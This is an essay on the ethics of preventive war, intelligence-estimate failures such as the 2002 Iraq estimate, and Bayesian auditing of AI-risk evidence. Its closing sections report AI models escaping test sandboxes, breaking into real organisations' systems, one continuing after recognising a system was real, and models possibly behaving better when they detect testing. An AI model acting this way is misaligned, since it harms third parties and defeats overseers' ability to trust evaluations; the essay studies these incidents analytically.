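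Jeff McMahan's objection to preventive war would stand even if intelligence were perfect. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006), McMahan argues that people become liable to defensive killing when they are morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. Soldiers carrying out an unjust attack usually meet that condition to some degree. But when a preventive war begins, the soldiers on the other side may not know of any plan to attack, and there may not be one. Most of them have only joined an army, as soldiers in peaceful countries do, and civilians have done even less.

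If a ruler has already decided on an unjust war, the ruler and the people knowingly preparing it are much like conspirators, and under McMahan's argument they have little protection from attack. A raid that destroyed a weapon and killed only them could be permissible, but a government cannot count on a war staying that small. Dipert reports that McMahan allows preventive war in rare cases. McMahan's argument implies that the harm averted must be much greater when the people killed are innocent than when they are liable.

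### The argument for a limited permission

Dipert first imagines a nation that knows with mathematical certainty that another will attack it without just cause in two years, that striking now would save many lives, and that nothing else would work. Forbidding it to act until the attack was close would seem pointless. The same holds for a person who lives where there are no police and whose neighbour has attacked before, has sworn to do so again and has just received a mortar. If these judgements are right, the imminence of an attack matters mainly because it indicates how much the defender knows.

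According to Dipert, just war doctrine requires a threat to be urgent because waiting usually brings more information and time to correct mistakes. The further off an attack is, the stronger the evidence must be, unless waiting is itself very dangerous. As a rough guide, Dipert makes the justification for war proportional to the probability of the attack multiplied by the harm it would do and the danger in waiting. Each of the three must also exceed a minimum, so a huge harm cannot compensate for a tiny probability, whereas it can under the break-even formula and Cheney's one percent doctrine.

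The required probability is high. Dipert requires overwhelming evidence that makes the attack "all but certain", and holds that a "somewhat likely" threat never justifies a preventive war. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius similarly allowed such wars on "moral certainty" of an attack but not on fear of one. Leaders must also check how often the same kind of source has misled them.

Dipert adds that if a government cannot persuade friendly states, especially those with their own intelligence services, it should treat that failure as strong evidence against its case. Other governments' approval is then a check on the facts, whether or not the law requires it. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane would build such checks into an institution. The check leaves much room for judgment. When Dipert applied it to the 2003 Iraq war, he thought support from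 Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough, even though France, Germany, Russia and Mexico opposed the war.

He was stricter about the weapons. He thought it was reasonable in 2003 to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons, but doubted that they threatened other nations seriously enough to justify war. He judged that the evidence for nuclear and biological weapons almost certainly fell short.

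Dipert's argument shows that a preventive war could be justified in principle, but it is less convincing on how often one would be. Dipert expects the number of justified cases to grow as surveillance improves, and points out that a government today may have better evidence of a future attack than earlier governments, relying on letters and word of mouth, had of attacks that had already happened. But satellites are good at finding missiles and reactors and much worse at revealing whether a government will use them, and McMahan calls states' ability to understand their adversaries' intentions "notoriously weak".

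One of Dipert's own examples supports McMahan. In 1953, as the Soviet Union acquired the hydrogen bomb, President Eisenhower quickly rejected a preventive attack. Dipert writes that almost none of Eisenhower's advisers shared his belief that the Soviet leaders could be deterred. They were deterred, so a war based on the advisers' prevailing view would have been a massive response to a false alarm.

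### The 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. D'Alessandra groups US officials' stated reasons into protecting Iranian protesters, changing the regime and self-defence. Without Security Council approval, only self-defence is a generally accepted ground for war.

Officials kept changing their account of the danger. Shortly before the war, President Trump warned that Iran was working on missiles that would "soon" reach the United States. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated that Iran could have an intercontinental missile by 2035 if it chose to build one. Trump also cited the nuclear programme, which he had declared "obliterated" after American bombing in June 2025. On 2 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave another reason, which he later withdrew. He said that Israel was going to attack anyway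 and that Iran would then have struck American forces. D'Alessandra cites the legal scholar Eliav Lieblich's reply that a state cannot claim to preempt retaliation for an attack it is helping to carry out.

Several reasons for a war can be true at once, but each needs its own evidence. Proof that Iran armed militias does not show that it was about to build a missile that could reach New York.

The best evidence of danger was Iran's uranium. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), a post on Duke University's Lawfire blog, defends the war and cites a stockpile of about 970 pounds enriched to 60%, which was days away from weapons grade. Iran had expelled international inspectors after the June bombing, and they could no longer confirm where the uranium was. The post relies on the contextual sense of imminence. Iran's air defences were weak after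 the 2025 fighting, and Rubio warned that in a year or 18 months Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could stop it.

These facts show that Iran could have built a bomb and that an attack would be harder later, but not that Iran had decided to build one, let alone use it. D'Alessandra also cites two Israeli scholars, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, who concluded that the 2025 bombing had set the programme back and so made the nuclear threat less imminent.

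The table compares the two first strikes under each standard.

| Standard | What the attacker must show | Israel, 1967 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caroline test | An attack so close that no alternative is left | Doubtful | Not shown |
| Walzer's sufficient threat | Hostile intention, active preparations, great risk in waiting | Met, in Walzer's view | Hostility clear, preparations for an attack not shown |
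| Last window | No later chance to avert the attack | Arguable | Arguable |
| Dipert's threshold | An attack that is all but certain | Doubtful | Not shown |

In April the US government stopped arguing that an attack had been imminent. The State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a memorandum from its legal adviser, argues that the United States and Israel had been in an armed conflict with Iran since at least June 2025. It argues that the ceasefire that month only paused the conflict, and that a state in an ongoing conflict need not show a new imminent threat before each operation. In a footnote, it adds that the last effective opportunity to stop a nuclear attack would come before Iran obtained the weapon.

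The lawyer Brian Finucane answers this in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026). Trump had announced the "Official END" of the June war, and the State Department had listed it among the wars he had ended. The memorandum names no Iranian attack on either country after that month. Finucane also accuses the department of confusing two bodies of law. The capture of a single soldier can begin an armed conflict for the purpose of applying the Geneva Conventions, so the existence of such a conflict cannot give a state a standing right to wage war. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did not become lawful because the two countries had been fighting since 2014. In 1981, after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the United States joined the Security Council's unanimous condemnation and held that another state's capacity to destroy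 a country was not in itself enough to justify force.

Defenders of the war reply that the law is unsettled on when a conflict ends, and that the United States and Iran had never made peace. The Lawfire post quotes law professors Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, who hold that the right of self-defence lasts until Iran loses the will or capacity to continue its attacks.

Luban's objection is damaging. If a ceasefire without a peace settlement lets either side resume the war, Iran, which American aircraft had bombed in June 2025, could lawfully have struck American bases first in February 2026. North and South Korea, whose war stopped in 1953 with an armistice but no peace treaty, could lawfully attack each other tomorrow. The State Department would presumably reject both conclusions.

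The war also did badly on the test of last resort. The Lawfire post points to decades of failed diplomacy, during which Iran kept enriching uranium and arming militias. But Just Security notes that shortly before the attack, the Omani mediators had said technical talks would continue the following week. By Rubio's own estimate, the window would not close for a year or more, so the United States had time to hold those talks.

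Proper authority is also in doubt. Neither Congress nor the Security Council authorised the war, although both houses of Congress narrowly rejected resolutions to curb it. American presidents of both parties have long claimed broad power to use force without a vote.

The humanitarian argument is stronger morally than legally. Iran's security forces killed at least 7,000 protesters, and perhaps as many as 30,000. But the killing peaked about a month before the first strikes, and D'Alessandra concludes that protecting people from it could not have been the motive for the war.

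Nine months later, the war continues. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end it, but according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), talks had stalled by 23 November and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at first. On 4 December, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Iran was calling its seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz non-negotiable, the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, and Trump thought it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes. Estimates of deaths across the region range from about 9,000 to more than 15,000. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed 156 people, 120 of them pupils.

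The Lawfire post, written in March, cites one civilian death for every ten targets as a sign of careful bombing. Even if that is right, it concerns how the United States and Israel fought. Proportionality in the decision to go to war compares all the harm leaders could foresee with the harm they expected to avert. It would be unfair to judge them by facts that came out later, but much of the war's harm was predictable. The State Department itself writes that Iran acted "as any reasonable observer would have expected" when it attacked its neighbours and closed the strait. Nobody will ever know whether Iran would have built a bomb and used it if the two countries had waited.

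### What carries over to AI policy

Most proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe are laws, and laws on testing, reporting or training do not kill people, so McMahan's objection does not apply to them and Dipert's demand for near certainty would be far too strict. A company that has to delay a model loses money, but it can appeal to a court, and a government that turns out to be wrong can lift the rule and pay compensation. A long moratorium might lead to deaths by delaying medical advances. Many ethical traditions treat delaying a benefit as less serious than killing, but those deaths still count against the moratorium. If a state enforces its policy with force, for example by bombing a rival's data centres, the standard for force applies again. The dead would include technicians and guards who had threatened no one.

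The requirements of last resort and proportionality still apply to regulation. Last resort becomes a duty to use the least burdensome measure that would work. A government that wants a moratorium should be able to explain why outside audits and tighter security at the laboratories would not be enough. It need not try them first, since their failure might be the catastrophe. Proportionality limits a measure's scope and duration, so a danger from the largest training runs does not justify restrictions on small university models.

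Luban's objection rests on generalisability, the requirement that a government should accept its own rule when others apply it. A power to close an AI company on secret evidence will pass to the next government, which may want to use it against a critic. If the United States may sabotage a Chinese laboratory because its future models might be dangerous, China may do the same to an American one. A moratorium that binds every country can pass this test more easily than a preventive war, because a halt that each country can verify removes a reason for rivals to fear each other, whereas permission to attack adds one.

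## How intelligence estimates of hidden threats go wrong

The break-even formula and the tests of just war doctrine both depend on an estimate of the danger, so a decision-maker has to check that estimate before relying on it. The best-documented failure is the American estimate, made in October 2002, of Iraq's weapons. Official inquiries in the United States and Britain later reviewed the secret files behind the case for war and published much of what they found.

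### The October 2002 estimate

US intelligence agencies give their shared view of a subject in a National Intelligence Estimate. In September 2002, while Congress was debating war, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for one on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's 2004 report, the agencies had never written one on that subject. They finished this one in about three weeks.

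In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons and probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents. All but one also judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb before the end of the decade. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no revived nuclear programme, no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones.

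President Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb, to explain the error. Its 2005 *Case Study* says the agencies got almost nothing right except that Iraq's missiles could fly further than the UN allowed.

### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement rested mainly on Iraq's attempts to buy tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy. The agencies learned of these attempts in 2001 and obtained samples from a shipment intercepted abroad. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, the government's main authority on nuclear matters, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be bodies for 81-millimetre rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

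The US Army's experts on conventional weapons, however, thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets and very unlikely to be meant for them. Since the nuclear specialists doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges, everyone should have been unsure. Instead, the CIA took the army's view as support for its own.

It also stressed that the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge, which every agency accepted. This is weak evidence, because Iraq would have bought tubes that would work in a centrifuge whether it was building centrifuges or rockets. In the estimate, most agencies still called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes, together with magnets and machine tools, "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme.

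The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, pointing to the very large number of tubes Iraq wanted, the way Iraq had tested them, and the unusual lack of secrecy about the purchase. The CIA told policymakers that the rocket explanation was probably a "cover story". Anyone who assumed this would treat Iraq's denials as support for the theory, just as they would a confession.

The US Energy Department rejected the aluminium tubes as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but still agreed that it was. Its reasons included reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger, which turned out to rest on forged documents. Counting the agencies that agreed would not have shown that one of them rejected the main argument.

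The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets, though Iraq had asked for more precision than its rockets seemed to need. The best explanation was that engineers working for a demanding boss had tightened the specifications to try to make the rockets more accurate, or simply to look effective. Analysts in Washington could hardly have guessed that, but they could have admitted that they did not know why Iraq wanted such precise tubes.

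### One source counted many times

Nearly everything US intelligence agencies believed about Iraqi mobile biological weapons factories came from one man, an Iraqi defector in Germany code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission found that the Defense Department officers who passed on his reports had not checked his reliability, and that CIA analysts trusted him because his story matched what they already believed.

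Serious doubts about Curveball emerged after the October estimate, while Secretary of State Colin Powell was preparing to present the evidence to the UN Security Council. Powell was trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech, but nobody told him about these doubts. He also used material from another source, whom officials had discredited almost a year earlier. The Defense Intelligence Agency had never recalled that source's report.

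The commission found that the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles the president receives each morning, ran so many items on the same themes that it gave an impression of confirmation even when every item came from a single source. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a threat is real, then receives five reports, each three times as probable if the threat is real as if it is not. Five independent reports would raise the probability to 96%, but if all five repeat one person's story, they would raise it only to 25%.

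British intelligence had similar trouble. *The mother of all post-mortems* (Jervis, 2017), a review of the 2016 report of Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, highlights a source who described glass spheres filled with poison gas. MI6 thought the description credible, although it noticed that the spheres were remarkably similar to a fictional weapon in the film *The Rock*.

### Caveats lost on the way to the public

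The classified estimate contained doubts. The agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes and had little on its chemical stockpile. The State Department's intelligence bureau explained at length why it dissented on the nuclear programme. The air force's intelligence director doubted that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents, because their small size suggested they were for reconnaissance.

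One week before Congress voted on the war, the CIA published an unclassified version of the estimate. Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the two texts and found "striking differences". The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words missing from the public version. The classified text opened with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The public version dropped "We judge that", so it presented an opinion as a fact. It also left out the admission that information was missing. Readers learned that all intelligence experts thought the tubes could work in centrifuges and that "some" thought Iraq wanted them for conventional weapons. They did not learn that the Energy Department was among those doubters.

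In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found that the government's public dossier on Iraq's weapons had pushed its claims as far as the available intelligence allowed, without making clear how thin that intelligence was. Chilcot's inquiry also concluded that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

The estimate's influence on the decision to invade is less clear. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, argues that intelligence failure cannot be blamed for the war, because the campaign to sell it began before the agencies wrote the estimate, and neither Bush nor his national security adviser read the whole estimate at the time. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, but Jervis suspects that by the end of 2002 intelligence officers knew the war would happen whatever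 they wrote, and stopped doing serious work on the question. If he is right, an audit is most useful before leaders have committed themselves.

### Plausible but too certain

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, spent many years studying the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of his book on the subject, explains that he considered the analysts' conclusion more plausible than the alternatives but blamed them for being too certain of it. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear programme, obstructed inspectors and failed to account for old stockpiles. Few people would have guessed that he had got rid of his weapons and still behaved as if he had something to hide.

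Members of the WMD Commission agreed in part. They thought the suspicion reasonable and did not expect spies to have learned what only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew. But they objected that analysts had let the suspicion harden into a presumption and had not told policymakers how little evidence supported it.

A less confident estimate might still have put the chance of some forbidden weapons above one half. That would have justified sending inspectors back, but fallen far short of the near certainty that Dipert requires for a preventive war.

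Hindsight makes the analysts look worse. Jervis says that if the weapons had been found, few people would have cared that the agencies had trusted weak sources or failed to examine their assumptions. A badly supported estimate can turn out to be right, so an audit has to examine how analysts reached their conclusions.

### The missiles in Cuba

Forty years earlier, US agencies had made the opposite mistake. In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was shipping large amounts of military equipment to Cuba. In an estimate dated 19 September, the agencies judged that the shipments were meant to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They thought the Soviets were unlikely to install medium-range nuclear missiles as well, because doing so would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October an American spy plane photographed missile sites on the island.

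Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, argued in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that his staff had weighed the evidence fairly and that there had been very little of it. The CIA's inspector general later searched more than a thousand reports from people in Cuba and found eight that might have pointed to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of the eight should have caused alarm, and none of those had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly disproved such reports.

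Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on Soviet leaders' record of caution in earlier crises. Kent wrote that they had missed the decision to put missiles in Cuba "because we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He took some comfort that the analysts had been right about how the United States would react, while Khrushchev had been wrong.

The defence is persuasive about the evidence but less so about the reasoning. The estimate noted that missiles in Cuba would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, so they had a motive. Leaders also sometimes take foolish risks. John McCone, the CIA's director, suspected that missiles were coming. Even if missiles were unlikely, the potential harm was so large that the break-even formula would have supported modest precautions such as extra reconnaissance flights.

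Kent also defended his office's decision not to revise the estimate before the photographs arrived. His board reopened an estimate only when the subject was important and firm new evidence differed significantly from the old view. Without such a rule, the staff would have rewritten estimates every day. But under this rule, analysts tend to overlook several weak reports that point the same way, which together can matter as much as one firm report.

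Kent warned that if analysts assumed the worst about every adversary to avoid being surprised again, leaders would either stop listening or take fright and adopt "a drastically wrong policy". His article also described many of the mental habits that mislead analysts. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, draws the lesson that knowing about such habits does not stop people from being misled by them.

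### How correcting one error fed the next

In November 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, US agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. After the war they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several methods of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected.

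According to the WMD Commission, this discovery influenced analysts for the next decade. In 1997 they thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that it had restarted work, but six years had passed since the war and they could not rule out that the five to seven years had already begun. Inspections stopped in 1998, which left the analysts with less information and more suspicion. By 2002 they were worried that they would be surprised again, as they had been in 1991.

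Tetlock and Mellers call this cycle of blame "accountability ping-pong". It also gives agencies a reason to keep their track records obscure, because a clear record would give critics more to attack.

The analysts had learned from 1991 that Iraq could hide a large programme. They were right to lower their estimate of how often a search would find one, but by 2002 many had gone further and stopped treating a search that found nothing as evidence at all.

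### What an empty search should do to an estimate

In the 2002 estimate, US intelligence agencies wrote that they were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's weapons work because Iraq was so good at deception. They expressed high confidence that they were missing parts of its programmes. The WMD Commission concluded that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by demanding evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons.

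Bayes' rule specifies how much an empty search should change an estimate. It multiplies the odds before the search by the likelihood ratio of the result. Suppose an analyst thinks it 80% likely that a country has hidden weapons, which is odds of 4 to 1. An inspection finds real weapons 70% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there are none. The chance of finding nothing is then 30% if the weapons exist and 95% if they do not. After an empty inspection, the probability that they exist is

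(0.8 × 0.30) / (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.24 / 0.43 ≈ 56%.

If the analyst thinks inspectors would be just as likely to find nothing whether or not there is anything to find, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80% no matter how many inspections there are.

The table starts from 80% in each row and keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%.

| How often an inspection finds real weapons | After one empty inspection | After three empty inspections | After one that reports weapons |
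|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56% | 11% | 98% |
| 30% | 75% | 62% | 96% |
| 5% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the bottom row, an inspection that reports weapons is also worthless as evidence, because inspectors would report weapons just as often if there were none. An analyst who dismisses every empty search must therefore also dismiss a discovery by the same inspectors. Few people who distrust inspections are willing to do that. They expect a discovery to raise the estimate and an empty search to leave it unchanged, which is inconsistent with Bayes' rule.

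The figures in the column for three inspections are valid only if each inspection is an independent test. If a country hides its weapons in trucks that always leave before inspectors arrive, every inspection will miss them, so three inspections that find nothing are only slightly stronger evidence that the weapons don't exist than one.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no weapons programmes when the invasion began the following March. Jervis finds it puzzling that neither American nor British intelligence reconsidered its estimate in the last month before the war, when Saddam was finally cooperating. He also points out that further inspections could never have proved for certain that Iraq had disarmed. Such proof was unnecessary, though, because the decision to go to war required strong evidence that Iraq was dangerous, and each inspection that found nothing weakened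 that evidence.

How much it weakened depends on how good the inspectors were, which people could reasonably disagree about. In 1991 inspectors had found evidence of uranium enrichment that Iraq was trying to hide, but Iraq withheld much of the information about its work until a senior official defected in 1995. The second row of the table may be nearer the truth than the first, and even there the probability ends well below where it started.

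### Putting numbers on words

Estimating how often analysts are wrong in general requires many judgements with clear probabilities attached. Famous failures alone are not enough, and agencies have usually expressed likelihood in words instead of numbers.

In 1951, Sherman Kent discovered that people can read the same words for probability very differently. His office had written that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia, and a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, which startled the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He describes the episode in an essay reprinted in the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*.

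The CIA analyst Sherman Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "almost certain" meant about 93% and "probable" about 75%. Many colleagues resisted it. In 1961, officers who reviewed the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs put its chances at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report thought readers would understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

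### The measured record

Analysts are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The largest published test of calibration on real intelligence reports is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014). It examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts, and two outside experts judged whether the predicted events had happened.

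The forecasts were good, with analysts on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most cautious on difficult questions and on the questions most important to policy. Moving each forecast a step further from 50%, for example from 75% to 90%, cut the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened from about 13 percentage points to 5.

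These results may not carry over to a case like Iraq. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts with unclear outcomes, about a fifth of those with numerical probabilities, though accuracy stayed high when they put these back and scored each outcome as a quarter, half or three-quarters true. They also left out judgements about why something had happened, and many of the forecasts concerned events that everyone could later see, such as whether a country would start a war within six months. With the tubes, analysts had to judge a hidden purpose. They seldom find out whether such judgements were right, so they have less chance to learn from them.

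In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) reached a much gloomier result with a different method. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries, nearly everyone attending four defence colleges in NATO countries. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements about world affairs were true, giving 63,130 judgements in total. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

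When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. They were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers, as statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

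Friedman also found a bias towards false alarms. He asked some officials how likely it was that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. Analysts asked "Is Iraq building centrifuges?" therefore tend to give that use a higher probability than analysts asked to divide 100% among the possible uses of the tubes.

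Some randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. They gave more cautious answers and made smaller errors, but their average score was still worse than if they had answered 50% to every question.

The two studies' results probably differ because Friedman's officials answered quickly and from intuition, while the Canadian analysts were specialists who wrote for demanding readers and had to defend each forecast to a manager. Review seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, since several agencies reviewed the Iraq estimate too. A decision-maker therefore needs to know the record of the people who made an estimate, rather than discounting every estimate by the same amount. If a group is right only 57% of the time when it claims 90% certainty, its warning can still justify an action worth taking at a 10% probability, but not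 a war that requires near certainty.

### A false report written with a chatbot

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode in September, citing four anonymous sources, whose account Schuler (2026) summarises in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. They said an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

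Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and that the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the episode could have led to human extinction, but that would have required a long series of escalations after the boarding.

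As with Curveball, readers trusted a conclusion without checking where it came from. The error happened faster this time because software can format a guess as a finished report in seconds, and readers had learned to associate that format with careful work. The operation stopped because somebody went back to the original evidence.

### A checklist for auditing an estimate

1. Separate what someone observed from what analysts inferred. Iraq's attempt to buy tubes was a fact, and its purpose was a guess.
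2. Trace each report to its original source, find out who has checked that source, and count repeated reports once.
3. For each main piece of evidence, ask how likely it would be if the threat were not real.
4. Before a search begins, write down how far an empty result would lower the estimate. Reopen the estimate when the result comes in.
5. Allow for an opponent who makes a mistake, as Khrushchev did.
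6. Read the dissents and find out which agency knows most about the disputed point.
7. Ask for numbers, and for the past record of the people who supply them.
8. Ask which earlier error the analysts are trying not to repeat.
9. Compare the summary that leaders and the public will see with the full text.

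## Testing estimates of AI catastrophe

Researchers have measured what AI models can do and demonstrated misbehaviour in laboratories, and there have been a few real incidents. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe nobody has yet seen also relies on theory and expert forecasts. An auditor should keep the observations separate from the inferences. The CIA failed to do this when it treated a guess about the purpose of Iraq's aluminium tubes as a finding.

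| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability measurements | That a model can do a dangerous task | Whether it would do so outside a test |
| Laboratory demonstrations | That a behaviour is possible under set conditions | How common it is in ordinary use |
| Real incidents | That a model and its safeguards failed in practice | Why the model acted as it did |
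| Theoretical argument | Why a behaviour might appear in future models | How probable it is |
| Expert forecasts | What informed people believe | Whether they have any skill at this question |

A high score on a capability test is fairly strong evidence that a model has the capability, but it can mislead if the model has seen the answers. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, about 34% of the tasks in the collection behind METR's well-known chart of AI progress have public solutions, which models have almost certainly seen in training. METR has since added new and harder tasks. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability, because the testers may not have gotten it to perform at its best.

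Tests also become less useful as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on a document by the AI company Anthropic, notes that models now score near the maximum on the company's best tests of automated research. Such tests can no longer show that a model falls short of a dangerous level.

Laboratory demonstrations test how a model tends to behave. One clear case of a model disabling its overseers refutes the claim that models never do so. But when researchers have told a model to pursue its goal "at all costs", the share of runs in which it misbehaves is weak evidence of how often it would misbehave for an ordinary customer.

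### The network intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. As Booth reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), the models hacked the systems surrounding the test, got out, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

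The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then gained wider privileges and moved through the internal network. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and that OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. According to the software developer Willison (2026), the models seem to have been trying to get the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI then improved its test security, but in September its agents again escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company stopped training to make further repairs.

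The first escape prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a Claude model broke into the systems of a real organisation. Three organisations were affected in total. In each of the six runs, Anthropic had asked the model to find a piece of information hidden on another machine and told it that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor running the tests.

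The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped software package to a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early on, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars gave the year as 2026.
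- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend. It told Congress much the same in a letter that it later walked back, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The faulty set-up explains how the models reached real systems, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that a system was real. OpenAI's case is stronger evidence about what models tend to do, because its models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out, whereas Anthropic's used a connection that was already open.

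Anthropic saw no sign that a model in its runs was pursuing a goal of its own. A model trying only to finish its task might have done everything that happened in July, and so might a model with hidden plans. The intrusions therefore do little to distinguish between those two explanations, with a likelihood ratio near 1. They are much better evidence that capable models will cross boundaries to complete a task, which could be dangerous in a hospital or a power grid even without hidden plans.

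Six of the 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, ended in an intrusion. An intrusion was possible only if the model came upon a real system it could break into, so this rate does not measure how often a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity.

The earliest Claude intrusion took place in April, but Anthropic found it only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two organisations Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing. The lack of known cases in June therefore did not show that models had never broken into outside networks, because nobody had searched for such intrusions.

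### When a clean test means little

A dangerous model that can tell a test from real use could behave well until researchers stop watching, a problem similar to the one American analysts had with inspections in Iraq. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that awareness of being tested may have weakened the company's alignment results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

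Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous tendency, and that a safe model gives an alarming result in 5% of tests. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that the model is dangerous:

| How often the test catches a dangerous model | After a clean result | After an alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

A model that usually recognises the test belongs in the second row, where a clean result is almost no evidence that the model is safe. An alarming result is also weaker evidence of danger there, because a larger share of the alarms comes from safe models.

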